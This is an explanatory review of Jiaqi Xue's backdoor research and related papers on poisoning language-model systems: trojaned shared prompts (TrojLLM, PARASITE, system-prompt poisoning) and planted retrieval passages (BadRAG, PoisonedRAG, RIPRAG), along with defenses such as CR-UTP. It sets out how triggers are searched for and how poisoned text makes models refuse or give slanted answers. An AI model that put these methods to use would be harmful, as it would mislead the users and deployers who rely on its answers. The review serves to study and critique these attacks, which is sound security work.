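# Jiaqi Xue's trojan research and what it means for trusting third-party prompts and deployed language models

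## Hidden triggers in language model systems and Jiaqi Xue's papers on them

A backdoor, or trojan, in a machine learning system is a planted behavior that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or topic. Jiaqi Xue, a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of Central Florida (UCF), is first author of two papers on backdoors that sit outside the language model and leave it as its developer released it. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) puts the backdoor in a reusable prompt, and *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts it in documents that a system looks up before it answers.

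Suppose, for example, that a program labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its owner tries it on a few thousand reviews, finds the labels nearly always right, and starts using it. But an attacker has made the program answer "positive" whenever a review contains one particular harmless word, even if the review is scathing. The owner didn't notice because hardly any of the test reviews contained the word. If the word has this effect in almost any review, it is a universal trigger, and the attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each review.

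### Planted and unplanted weaknesses

Someone has to build a backdoor, or trojan, into a network beforehand, whereas an adversarial input exploits a weakness that nobody put there and that an attacker finds by probing the finished network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. It is the final report of TrojAI, a program on detecting backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, also lists "evasion" and "backdoor poisoning" as separate attacks.

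If a small change to an input reliably flips a model's answer, the cause could be a planted trojan or an ordinary weakness to adversarial inputs. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout the program. Its evaluators tried to make the planted behavior stand out by making their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, but this only partly worked. They also found what they call natural trojans, shortcuts a model learns from its training data with no attacker involved. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit that much like a planted trigger.

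The distinction still matters in practice because a planted behavior comes from a supplier. A deployer can stop using that supplier, but doing so won't fix a weakness the model developed on its own. *TrojLLM* contains attacks of both kinds. In one, the attacker leaves a benign prompt unchanged and searches for a word that flips the model's answers, which Xue and colleagues themselves class as an adversarial attack. In the other, the attacker also alters the prompt, and only this attack is a backdoor in the strict sense.

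### Where a planted behavior can sit

The best-studied place to hide a trigger is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The supplier is whoever trained the model or fine-tuned a copy and passed it on. Reese and colleagues point out that many organizations take models from vendors and open repositories but can see little or none of the training data. They describe three methods of attack: poisoning that data, editing the weights directly, or tampering with the model's architecture. Only the provider can inspect the weights of a model sold as an online service. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but reading billions of numbers does not reveal how the model will respond to a particular word.

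The second place is the fixed prompt, the text that a deployer adds to every user's input to tell the model its task. Deployers can write it themselves or get it from someone else, and Xue and colleagues name prompt-sharing services such as PromptSource and Riku.AI as routes for a poisoned one. Users usually can't see the prompt. The deployer can read all of it, but that may not help much. Prompts found by automatic search, including the clean ones from which *TrojLLM* starts, tend to be short runs of unrelated word fragments, so a clean prompt looks as odd as a poisoned one. Some systems use "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that people can't read.

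Retrieved documents are the third place. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever searches a collection of text, the corpus, for passages relevant to a question, and the system gives those passages to the language model along with the question. In *BadRAG*, Xue and colleagues explain that the retriever turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and compares it with a vector for each passage, usually by taking the dot product or cosine of the two. The model then writes its answer from the few highest-scoring passages and what it learned in training. Operators like this arrangement because they can add new passages without retraining anything.

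That convenience also means that the text can come from many suppliers. A corpus may draw on Wikipedia or Reddit, where the public writes the text, or on datasets that a collection agency has compiled. The operator can read any passage in the corpus, but reading all of them is much harder. In *BadRAG*'s main experiments, the ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, or one in every 2,500.

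Which of these places an attacker can reach depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by these elements, along with the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with white-box access can also read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Gradients make the search for a trigger much faster.

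*TrojLLM* assumes the attacker has only black-box access, as an ordinary customer of a model's online interface, and a handful of labeled examples (sixteen per category in the experiments). *BadRAG* assumes the attacker can add a few passages to the corpus and has white-box access to the retriever, but knows nothing about the language model. Xue and colleagues defend the white-box assumption on the ground that popular retrievers such as Contriever are free to download, so an attacker can study the same one a victim runs.

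TrojAI used a different threat model, in which an outside party builds a model and the buyer checks it on delivery with automated tools. A model could pass every check and still be used with a poisoned prompt or corpus.

### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the system does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the system's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

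Attack success rate is easy to inflate. A review classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews its clean accuracy is only 50%, so its owner would discard it. Xue and colleagues saw a similar result in *TrojLLM* when they tried a stripped-down version of the attack that paired a fixed rare word with a search for the prompt alone. With the language model RoBERTa-large, it reached 98.1% attack success and 47.3% clean accuracy on film reviews, and 93.9% and 26.1% on news stories in four categories, where guessing gets 25%. Those prompts broke the classifier rather than hiding a trigger in it. The full method had a slightly lower success rate on the film reviews, 96.7%, but kept clean accuracy at 93.7%, which makes it much more dangerous.

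An attack success rate also needs a baseline. If the attacker wants the answer "positive" and half the reviews in the test set really are positive, a perfect classifier with no backdoor will give that answer half the time. A 50% success rate measured over the whole set would therefore be no evidence of an attack.

An attack on a system with retrieval works only if the planted passage reaches the model and then changes what the model writes. It can succeed at the first step and fail at the second, so *BadRAG* reports the success of each step separately.

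### Xue's career and papers

Xue began doctoral study in January 2023, according to *Jiaqi Xue CV*, after earning a bachelor's degree at Chongqing University in 2022. Xue's adviser is Qian Lou, an assistant professor who was previously a senior research scientist at Samsung Research AI Center, according to the University of Central Florida (UCF) page *Qian Lou*. Two of *TrojLLM*'s authors were at Samsung Research America, where Xue interned under Xun Chen from May to August 2024, studying attacks on language models and RAG. An earlier version of Xue's CV links the internship to *BadRAG*, which Chen co-authored. Xue's most frequent collaborators are Lou and Mengxin Zheng, who was at Indiana University Bloomington when *TrojLLM* appeared and has since moved to UCF.

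The papers on backdoors and triggers fall within about two years:

- **2022:** ESTAS, a preprint with Lou on backdoors in encoders that learn from unlabeled data.
- **2023:** *TrojLLM*, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.
- **2024, attacks:** *BadRAG*; TrojFSP, on backdoors in prompts tuned from a few examples; TrojFair and BadFair, on models that treat one group unfairly once a trigger appears.
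- **2024, defenses:** SSL-Cleanse, which looks for backdoors in encoders and tries to remove them; CR-UTP, which certifies that a model's predictions hold up against universal triggers.

Zheng is first author of TrojFSP, Lou is first author of CR-UTP, and Zheng and Xue share first authorship of SSL-Cleanse, according to the papers' conference listings and Xue's ACL Anthology page. ESTAS and *BadRAG* were still preprints in autumn 2025, when Xue's CV listed both as "Under Review".

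Four of the five 2024 papers among the selected publications on Xue's homepage concern backdoors or triggers, while five of the six from 2025 and 2026 concern encrypted or private computation. The sixth tests watermarks in machine-written text. Xue's interest in encrypted computation predates this shift, since a 2022 preprint dealt with neural networks that run on encrypted data.

Xue's newer work is only partly about security. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) studies private inference, in which a client gets a model's answer without revealing the data behind the question. It first shows that a malicious client can manipulate the output with a third to an eighth of the queries that earlier black-box attacks needed, then presents a protocol that cuts the success of such attacks by about 92%. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) deals instead with choosing the language model and answer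 length that give the best quality for the money.

The same group has continued to study backdoors in prompts without Xue. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a key phrase in the user's question and a hidden template in one compromised agent among several. Each part looks harmless alone, and the harm begins when the system's routing brings them together.

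### The argument for distrust

A deployed classifier's answer depends on its weights, its prompt and the input, and only the input changes from one use to the next. Xue and colleagues infer in *TrojLLM* that a prompt fixed for a task "essentially becomes an extension of the LLMs' parameters". If that is right, the prompt can carry a backdoor just as the parameters can, and the attacker needs neither access to the model nor a training run. A deployer could verify that every byte of a model matches the original and still be running a system with a backdoor.

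In *BadRAG*, Xue and colleagues extend the idea to a corpus drawn from public sources. The parallel is a little loose, because a poisoned prompt is present for every input while a poisoned passage reaches the model only for certain questions. The retriever returns the attacker's passage when a question contains the trigger and legitimate text otherwise. The language model answers from the text it receives, so it needs no hidden rule of its own.

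The comparison with parameters holds up well for behavior but less well for repair. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor from a model's weights an unsolved problem, whereas a deployer who suspects a prompt can quickly replace it. Suspecting the prompt is the hard part, because clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. The argument also depends on how often people use prompts and documents from strangers. This is probably common for documents, since access to outside text is much of the reason for using RAG. It is less clear for prompts. *TrojLLM* names the sharing sites but has no figures on how many deployers run classifiers on prompts from them.

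Xue appears to have published no interviews or policy writing, so these views come from co-authored papers. *TrojLLM* has seven authors and *BadRAG* has six. Both papers include nearly identical impact statements addressed to system administrators, developers and policymakers. The statements name healthcare and finance as areas of serious risk and call for stronger countermeasures, but they don't recommend a particular rule or standard.

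## How TrojLLM ties a trigger to a shared prompt

Xue and colleagues assume that TrojLLM's attacker has only black-box access to a language model and sixteen labeled examples per category. Without changing the model, the attacker sends it the examples through its online interface (API) with one trial prompt after another and reads back the probability it assigns to each label. The attacker then uploads a finished prompt to a sharing site, and someone else downloads it and uses it for classification.

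The attacker's formal objective is to find a prompt and a trigger that together maximize the sum of two scores. One score is for correct labels on ordinary inputs, and the other is for the attacker's chosen label on inputs that contain the trigger.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison some of the training examples, but that works badly here, where a film-review classifier has only 32. When Xue and colleagues adapted three existing poisoning methods to the task, clean accuracy fell sharply as they poisoned more of the examples. Trying every combination is also impractical, because a four-token prompt and a one-token trigger (a token is a word or word fragment), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, allow about 3 × 10²³ possibilities.

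### Three searches in a row

A small language model, distilGPT-2, proposes the text. Xue and colleagues freeze all of it except one added layer, which they train by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a candidate, the attacker tries it on the examples through the API, and the resulting reward makes similar candidates more or less likely next time. The attack runs this kind of search three times:

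1. **Prompt.** The generator looks for a short prompt, two tokens long in the experiments, that makes the model label ordinary inputs correctly. Xue and colleagues call it the prompt seed.
2. **Trigger.** The attacker keeps the seed fixed and searches for a trigger that moves inputs to the attacker's label. Ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger, so this search can't lower clean accuracy.
3. **Added tokens.** The attacker keeps both the seed and the trigger and adds tokens to the prompt, usually two. The reward now counts correct labels without the trigger as well as the attacker's label with it.

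The attacker calculates the reward from a margin, which is the probability of the wanted label minus the probability of the most likely other label. A positive margin is multiplied by 200 and a negative one by 180. If the model gives the wanted label 0.8 and the other label 0.2, the margin is 0.6 and the reward is 0.6 × 200 = 120. If those probabilities are swapped, the reward is −0.6 × 180 = −108. Because the two weights are close, the reward is nearly proportional to the margin, but positive margins count slightly more.

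In the last search, the attacker adds the margin for a clean input to the margin for a triggered input before multiplying, so a high clean margin can make up for a trigger that fails. Margins of 0.9 and −0.1 score 160, the same as 0.4 and 0.4, although the trigger didn't work in the first case. It therefore helps to start from a prompt and trigger that are both already good.

Xue and colleagues also tried searching for the prompt and trigger at the same time. With RoBERTa-large, this gave 76.1% clean accuracy and 52.9% attack success on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, and 58.3% and 27.4% on AG's News, a news set with four categories. If the test inputs include ones that already belong to the target category, a classifier with no backdoor would show attack success of about 50% and 25%, so the joint search may have planted almost no backdoor. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor results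 to the size of the search space and the conflict between the two goals. Changing one word of a prompt can also undo the trigger's effect, so the generator's best choice keeps changing as it searches.

### What the attack achieved in 2023

With a one-token trigger, the full TrojLLM method reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 96.7% attack success on SST-2 movie reviews with RoBERTa-large. With GPT2-large, the figures were 89.5% and 98.4%. BadPrompt, an earlier attack with access to gradients, needed at least three trigger tokens to reach 97.1% attack success on the same reviews with RoBERTa-large. Clean accuracy varied more across models than attack success did. With BERT-large, the trigger worked 99.0% of the time, but the classifier was right on only 82.0% of reviews without the trigger.

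The prompts and triggers also worked on models besides the ones the attacker searched with. A pair found on RoBERTa-base had a 98.3% attack success rate on that model and 98.7% on the larger RoBERTa-large. For a pair found on RoBERTa-large, the rate fell from 96.7% on that model to 91.9% on a distilled version of RoBERTa. An attacker could therefore search on a small, cheap model, at least within one model family.

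All of these models are small by current standards, and Xue and colleagues used them mainly to assign labels. Researchers have since tried other attacks on prompts for chat models, including Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and for reasoning models.

### Does the prompt carry the backdoor?

The idea that a prompt acts as an extension of the model's parameters holds only if the prompt contributes to the trigger's effect. If a trigger flips the answer under any sensible prompt, the attacker has found a weakness in the model, and distributing a poisoned prompt adds little to the attack.

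On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, the trigger reaches 93.7% attack success with just the clean prompt seed, and the extra prompt tokens raise that by only three points. Xue and colleagues report an average gain of about 4.1 points from the added tokens.

The evidence is better for AG's News, where TrojLLM varies trigger length and the number of added prompt tokens separately. The table gives attack success on RoBERTa-large.

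| Trigger length | Clean prompt seed | One token added | Two tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.79% | 46.92% | 61.29% |
| 2 tokens | 70.33% | 76.80% | 94.43% |
| 3 tokens | 94.17% | 96.18% | 98.58% |
| 4 tokens | 97.31% | 98.01% | 98.83% |

With a two-token trigger, adding two prompt tokens raises attack success from 70.33% to 94.43%. Adding a third trigger token instead raises it slightly less. Clean accuracy stays between 80% and 83% throughout. So the prompt helps a weak trigger a good deal but makes little difference to a strong one. A stricter test would also add two tokens chosen only for accuracy, to check whether the extra length alone helps the trigger.

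The clearest result comes from style transfer rather than classification. GPT-2-xl rewrote sentences from a dataset of Shakespeare's lines and their modern versions in a different style, and an automatic classifier scored the style of the output. The attacker wanted the style score to drop sharply when the trigger appeared, while the text stayed fluent and kept its meaning. With a clean prompt, the style score was 67.2 without the trigger and 66.8 with it. With the poisoned prompt, adding the trigger lowered the score from 65.5 to 32.5, while content and fluency barely changed.

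This is how a backdoor in a prompt should behave, since neither the trigger nor the poisoned prompt does much damage without the other. But the result comes from one experiment on one old model, reported in the paper's appendix. The main results are all on classification, where the evidence for this behavior is weaker.

The same figures cast doubt on the defense Xue and colleagues propose. They observe that removing tokens lowers a clean prompt's accuracy a lot but a poisoned prompt's only a little, because the poisoned prompt's added tokens were never needed for accuracy. A deployer could therefore treat a small drop as a warning and keep trimming the prompt until accuracy falls substantially. But trimming the SST-2 prompt back to its seed would leave a trigger that still works 93.7% of the time. The check also depends on how this attack builds its prompts. A wordy but innocent prompt written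 by a person might also lose little accuracy when trimmed, and so look poisoned.

### When the trigger is "great"

The trigger for RoBERTa-large on SST-2 was the word "great". The model classifies each review by choosing between two label words, "great" and "terrible", so the trigger is also one of the possible answers. Xue and colleagues don't name the attacker's target label in the paper. If it was the positive label, the search found that putting "great" in a review makes the model more likely to answer "great". The trigger would be much more surprising if the target was the negative label.

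Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, try to recover the trigger from a model with a backdoor trained into its weights. They discount words that naturally push a model toward a label, as "magnificent" does toward "positive". They say using such a word is "not really an attack", because the model isn't really wrong to respond that way, and that an attacker would avoid a word so easy to detect. They don't discuss TrojLLM, but the argument applies to any search for a word that changes a label.

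Words that already favor the target label are also common. In a small model called FLAN-T5, before any fine-tuning or poisoning, Li and colleagues found 3,088 single tokens that each gave "positive" a probability above 0.8. They excluded these tokens before searching for triggers, and penalized candidates that the model represents much like genuine members of the target class. The trigger reward in TrojLLM has no such penalty and depends only on the margin, so the search can easily find a word that already favors the target label.

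The objection is only partly right, because a scathing review with "great" added is still scathing, and a classifier that calls nearly all such reviews positive is making a serious mistake. But the model would make the same mistake without an attacker's prompt, so these reviews are ordinary adversarial inputs rather than evidence of a backdoor. "Great" is also common in real reviews, so some negative ones could cause the mistake by accident. This would barely lower clean accuracy, since most reviews containing the word are probably positive.

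Among the triggers for other models, "Thank" and "enhances" lean positive, but "Join", "Keep" and "Subscribe" have no obvious connection with liking a film. A word's apparent meaning can mislead, though, because Li and colleagues' search also found foreign words and an oddly split fragment of "deficiency" that favored the positive label. Testing a trigger with an unrelated clean prompt would be a better way to tell whether it favors that label on its own.

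### Would anyone use such a prompt?

TrojLLM's gibberish prompts didn't stand out among other automatically found prompts in 2023. Gibberish is a bigger handicap for the attack with a chat model, because a deployer can describe the task in a plain sentence and has little reason to download a prompt that makes no sense.

Somebody must also put the trigger into the input. That is easy if the attacker writes the text under review, such as spam or a seller's fake product reviews, but much harder if the inputs are a company's own records. Sharing the prompt also helps the attacker because they then know exactly what text the victim places around each input. Even an attacker who shared a clean prompt would know this, and could then search for a word that defeats the prompt.

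*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025), earlier titled *CAIN*, gets around both problems. The attack produces a readable system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model) that makes the model go wrong only when a user asks about a chosen subject. The question itself is the trigger, so nobody has to add a special word to it.

The attack has two steps and, like TrojLLM, needs no access to the model's weights. First, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided by how well the target model answers ordinary questions and how badly it answers the target question. The attacker then makes small changes to the most influential words, such as typos and synonyms, and keeps those that help. Pham and Le searched with 10 phrasings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested the resulting prompt on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. They put the cost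 at about $2 per target.

They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-7B's score on the target questions fell from 100 with a hand-written prompt to 28.2 with the poisoned one, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 52.1 to 44.0. GPT-4o-mini fell from 99.3 to 52.4 on the target questions, while its ordinary score rose slightly, from 68.2 to 71.4. These drops are large, but the attack is much less reliable than the near-certain triggers in TrojLLM, since GPT-4o-mini still gave an exactly correct answer about half the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better under attack, scoring 69.5 on the target questions and 61.0 on the ordinary ones.

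Forcing a particular false answer also worked only partly. On questions with two options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0 for the attacker's answer, up from 51.3 without a system prompt. DeepSeek-7B scored 58.9, up from 39.4. Random guessing would give the attacker's answer half the time, so DeepSeek's result is not very impressive.

PARASITE's prompts are much harder to spot than gibberish. When Pham and Le asked GPT-5 to look for malicious prompts, it caught about 81% of those made by a rival attack called ECLIPSE. GPT-5 and the other filters they tried each caught fewer than 7% of PARASITE's. Correcting the typos didn't reliably help either. After GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the prompts, DeepSeek's score for the attacker's answer on two-option questions fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. Pham and Le did not test whether people notice anything odd, which matters because the attack relies on people choosing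 to download the prompt.

Pham and Le describe TrojLLM as a "user-side attack" that puts triggers in users' queries rather than in system prompts. That description fits the trigger but omits the poisoned prompt, which is the focus of Xue and colleagues' strongest evidence. Pham and Le's main experiments don't include TrojLLM, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, show that an attacker may not need a search. They write the malicious instructions in plain language. One strategy is to tell the model to shift all its scores or to lean toward one answer. Another is to supply worked examples with wrong answers, which the attacker can reinforce in a long conversation by planting a few questions at the start. The subtlest is to give examples that reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. An example might correctly find that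 9.8 is greater than 9.7, but do so by comparing 8 with 7 as whole numbers. A model that copies this method will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8.

Guo and Cai report that these strategies work on ordinary and reasoning models, including when the user asks for step-by-step reasoning. However, they define an attack very broadly. The altered prompt only has to change the model's output for every question in some set, which a harmless edit could also do. An instruction to lower every score isn't a backdoor, and a deployer who measured clean accuracy would probably catch it. The false examples are closer to a backdoor because they mainly affect inputs that resemble them.

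A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing a crude instruction in a prompt, but PARASITE is meant to go unnoticed even then. Both pairs of researchers made their own poisoned prompts and treated marketplaces and app stores as possible routes to victims, so their results are little evidence of how often people download malicious prompts in practice.

### Learned prompts and a certified defense

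Xue's group extended the attack to soft prompts, which consist of numbers rather than words. A user sends a small dataset to a service that tunes a prompt, and a malicious provider returns one with a backdoor. In *TrojFSP*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) report attack success above 99% with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. They poison only selected tokens of the prompt to avoid overfitting the few available examples, and train the prompt to increase the model's attention to the trigger. A TrojFSP prompt doesn't look suspicious for being unreadable, since all soft prompts are, but the victim has to trust a tuning service instead of a website.

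The group's defense, *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024), treats TrojLLM as a universal change to the input text, alongside attacks that involve no poisoned prompt. It hides a random selection of words, classifies many such versions of the input, and takes a vote. If most versions no longer contain the trigger, the trigger fails to change the result. The aim is a certificate, a statistical guarantee that changing up to a certain number of words would not alter the answer.

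To hide a one-word trigger in more than half the versions, the defender must mask more than 50% of the words. For a trigger of r words, the masked share must exceed the r-th root of 0.5, which is about 71% for two words and 79% for three. AG's News stories average 38 words and TrojLLM's usual trigger for them has three tokens, so the classifier would have only about eight words to work from. Lou and colleagues found that simply raising the masked share from 30% to 80% cut attack success by about 6% and accuracy by about 35%.

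Lou and colleagues look for prompts that still work when words are missing from the input. They use nearly the same search as TrojLLM, with one reward for labeling masked inputs correctly and another for matching the original prompt's answers on the full text. The defense then combines the answers from several of these prompts by vote. They report about 15% higher certified accuracy and about 35% lower attack success than earlier defenses. The defense needs many model calls for every input, and deployers must run their own prompt search. A deployer who can run that search has much less reason to download a stranger's prompt.

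## How BadRAG plants triggers in retrieved documents

BadRAG only requires its victim to search a corpus that strangers can add text to, whereas TrojLLM requires the victim to download a stranger's prompt. The attacker has a copy of the system's retriever but doesn't know the language model, and alters neither. As Xue and colleagues point out, the attacker needn't choose a victim in advance. Anyone who runs the same retriever over a corpus containing the planted passages becomes one.

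For example, if a user asks such a system to analyze Donald Trump's immigration policy, the retriever returns the attacker's passage and the answer is hostile. The same question about Joe Biden retrieves ordinary text and gets a normal answer.

### Getting a passage retrieved for one topic

In BadRAG's experiments, each passage's score is the dot product of its vector, or embedding, and the question's, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results.

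The attacker wants a passage that scores high against questions containing the trigger and low against all others. Xue and colleagues write this goal as a contrastive loss, a number that falls as the attack improves:

loss = −ln [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ]

Here s is the passage's similarity to a triggered question, and s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to ordinary questions. The full objective averages this loss over many questions.

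If the passage has a similarity of 2 to the triggered question and 0 to each of three ordinary ones, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. Raising the first similarity to 4 cuts the loss to about 0.05. But if the passage has a similarity of 2 to all four questions, the loss is 1.39, the same as if every similarity were 0. The loss therefore penalizes passages that turn up for every question, which an operator would soon notice.

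The formula doesn't include the rest of the corpus, so a low loss doesn't guarantee retrieval. A passage can separate triggered from ordinary questions very well and still lose its place to a legitimate passage that scores higher.

The attacker starts with a row of placeholder tokens and replaces them one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would reduce the loss most. The attacker then puts the resulting short run of meaningless text in front of a longer, readable passage that will influence the answer.

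A topic such as the Republican Party has many possible triggers, including politicians' names and phrases like "Red States". One passage can't easily match them all, because questions containing different triggers have different embeddings. Planting a separate passage for each trigger would take a lot of text, so BadRAG makes one passage per trigger, groups those with similar embeddings, and optimizes a single merged passage for each group. Ten merged passages achieved a 98.2% retrieval rate. Without the grouping, ten passages achieved 29.6% and 200 achieved 71.5%.

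### How good is the 98.2% result?

The 98.2% figure is for the Contriever retriever on Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions. Xue and colleagues ran the same test with two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE, and on two other question sets. The first number in the table is the percentage of triggered questions for which a planted passage ranked first, and the second is the percentage for which one ranked in the top ten.

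| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 99.1 | 99.8 / 100 |
| DPR | 13.9 / 16.9 | 22.8 / 35.7 | 21.6 / 42.9 |
| ANCE | 61.6 / 74.9 | 16.3 / 29.6 | 63.9 / 81.5 |

The attack usually failed against DPR. DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO, and the attack succeeded least often against each retriever on its own training set. The Contriever version in the test had only general pre-training. Tuning a retriever on the kind of questions its users ask may therefore give some protection, though three retrievers are too few to be sure.

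The trigger was very selective in every case. With Contriever on Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for only 0.21% of questions without a trigger.

Xue and colleagues say that ten passages are "0.04% of the corpus", which is right for SQuAD's 23,215 passages but not for this test. They list 2.6 million passages for Natural Questions, and ten of those are about 0.0004%. They don't explain the difference. If they searched all 2.6 million, the attack needed to poison only about a hundredth of the share they claim. If they searched a sample of about 25,000, the planted passages faced far less competition than they would in the full corpus, and the 98.2% is less impressive.

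The triggered questions were also artificial, because Xue and colleagues inserted triggers at random places in existing questions. A real question about Republican politics would match many legitimate passages, and the planted passage would have to outrank them. The experiments on slanted answers are more realistic in this respect, since they used questions that ChatGPT wrote about each topic.

### Refusals and slanted answers

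BadRAG's first way of changing the answer is to make the model refuse. The planted text leads the model to treat the retrieved material as sensitive, and its safety training then makes it refuse. On Natural Questions queries containing a trigger, GPT-4's refusal rate rose from 0.01% to 74.6% and Claude 3 Opus's from 0.03% to 99.5%. Simply telling GPT-4 to ignore the retrieved text produced refusals only 2.38% of the time.

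Xue and colleagues don't name the retriever behind these results, but it was almost certainly Contriever. Claude could hardly have refused 99.5% of the questions unless it received a planted passage nearly every time, and DPR and ANCE retrieved planted passages far less often. If the system had used DPR and passed ten passages to the model, the attack could have affected only about 17% of the questions.

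The second method slants the answer with real articles. The attacker collects true but one-sided coverage of a topic and makes it easy to retrieve. Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 questions on each topic and rate the answers from −5 to +5. The share of GPT-4's answers about Donald Trump that were rated negative rose from 0.22% to 72%, and Claude 3's rose from 0.03% to 52.5%. For TikTok, GPT-4's share rose from 3% to 79.2%. The answers otherwise seemed about as good as before, and GPT-4's average quality score on the Trump questions fell from 7.56 to 7.31 out of 10.

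A rating of −1 counts as negative, so the 72% doesn't measure how hostile the answers were. Whether the model did anything wrong is also debatable, since a system that retrieves critical articles and writes a critical answer is working as designed, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in the articles. The harm comes from letting an attacker choose them. The slant is therefore harder to defend against than the refusals, which users would notice and report.

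These results are for models that developers replaced long ago. A newer model might refuse less readily, but it would still have to base its answer on the documents it gets.

### Attacks on questions and attacks on topics

The best-known attack of this kind, *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues, targets individual questions. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants text that makes the system give that answer. One version copies the question into the planted text so that the retriever will find it, and another uses the retriever's gradients. Xue and colleagues argue that such an attack fails when a user words the question differently, whereas BadRAG works on any question about the topic.

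Later evidence suggests that *BadRAG* overstates how much rewording a question weakens PoisonedRAG. In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) had a system reword each question before searching. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and rose from 59% to 60% on HotpotQA. BadRAG's real advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to guess which questions people will ask.

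Phantom, which Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues released at about the same time as BadRAG, is more similar to it. Phantom uses a single planted document that the retriever returns when a natural trigger word appears in the question. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes both as white-box attacks that can change an answer's tone. The main difference it lists is that Phantom exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, while BadRAG exploits the model's reasoning about what it reads.

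### Citations and a benchmark of poisoning attacks

Researchers now routinely cite BadRAG as a known attack. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) credits it with extending poisoning to whole groups of questions. The defense papers *TriShieldRAG* (2026) and *PRA-RAG* (2026) cite it, as does *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark from October. BadRAG still seems to be only a preprint, and *RADAR* (2026), a defense paper from May, cites it as one.

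*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defenses on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks are much less effective on the expanded versions, where the corpus holds more correct texts, which supports the idea that poisoning works best where good information is scarce.

### Does the attacker need inside access?

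Xi and colleagues criticize white-box attacks for the "unrealistic assumption of a naive RAG pipeline", with one embedding model and one language model. They don't cite BadRAG, but BadRAG's experiments fit that description. Many current systems use hybrid search, which combines several ways of finding passages. They may also use a reranker, a second model that compares the best candidates with the question and reorders them. An outside attacker can't compute gradients through such a system.

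Xi and colleagues tested an attack that optimizes text against Contriever and plants it in such a system, using PoisonedRAG's gradient version rather than BadRAG. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with one planted document. The simpler system uses Contriever and a reranker, and the complex one merges results from two other embedding models and a reranker.

| Language model | Attack | Simpler system | Complex system |
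|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | Gradients from Contriever | 28% | 22% |
| GLM4-9B | Question copied into the text | 35% | 29% |
| GLM4-9B | RIPRAG | 72% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gradients from Contriever | 19% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Question copied into the text | 26% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | RIPRAG | 38% | 52% |

Text optimized with gradients did worse than a copy of the question, even on the simpler system, where the attacker had the right retriever, so a mismatch between retrievers can't fully explain the result. Xi and colleagues suggest that the garbled text makes a document less credible to the language model, and the reranker may also have ranked it lower. BadRAG's passages also start with garbled text, so they could have the same problem.

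RIPRAG, their own attack, requires no knowledge of the system's components. A small language model writes a false document, which the attacker adds to the corpus before asking the target question. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the system gives the wrong answer, and a second reward favors documents that resemble the question. Training took about one GPU-hour, compared with three for the gradient attack.

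But this attack also assumes that the attacker can plant documents and ask questions many times. Training typically takes hundreds to thousands of such rounds, according to the preprint version of *RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025). That is easy with a test database but would be slow and conspicuous on Wikipedia, where editors can remove a false document before any chatbot reads it. At least one of the successful documents also opened by explaining how to get the wrong answer, which any human reader would notice.

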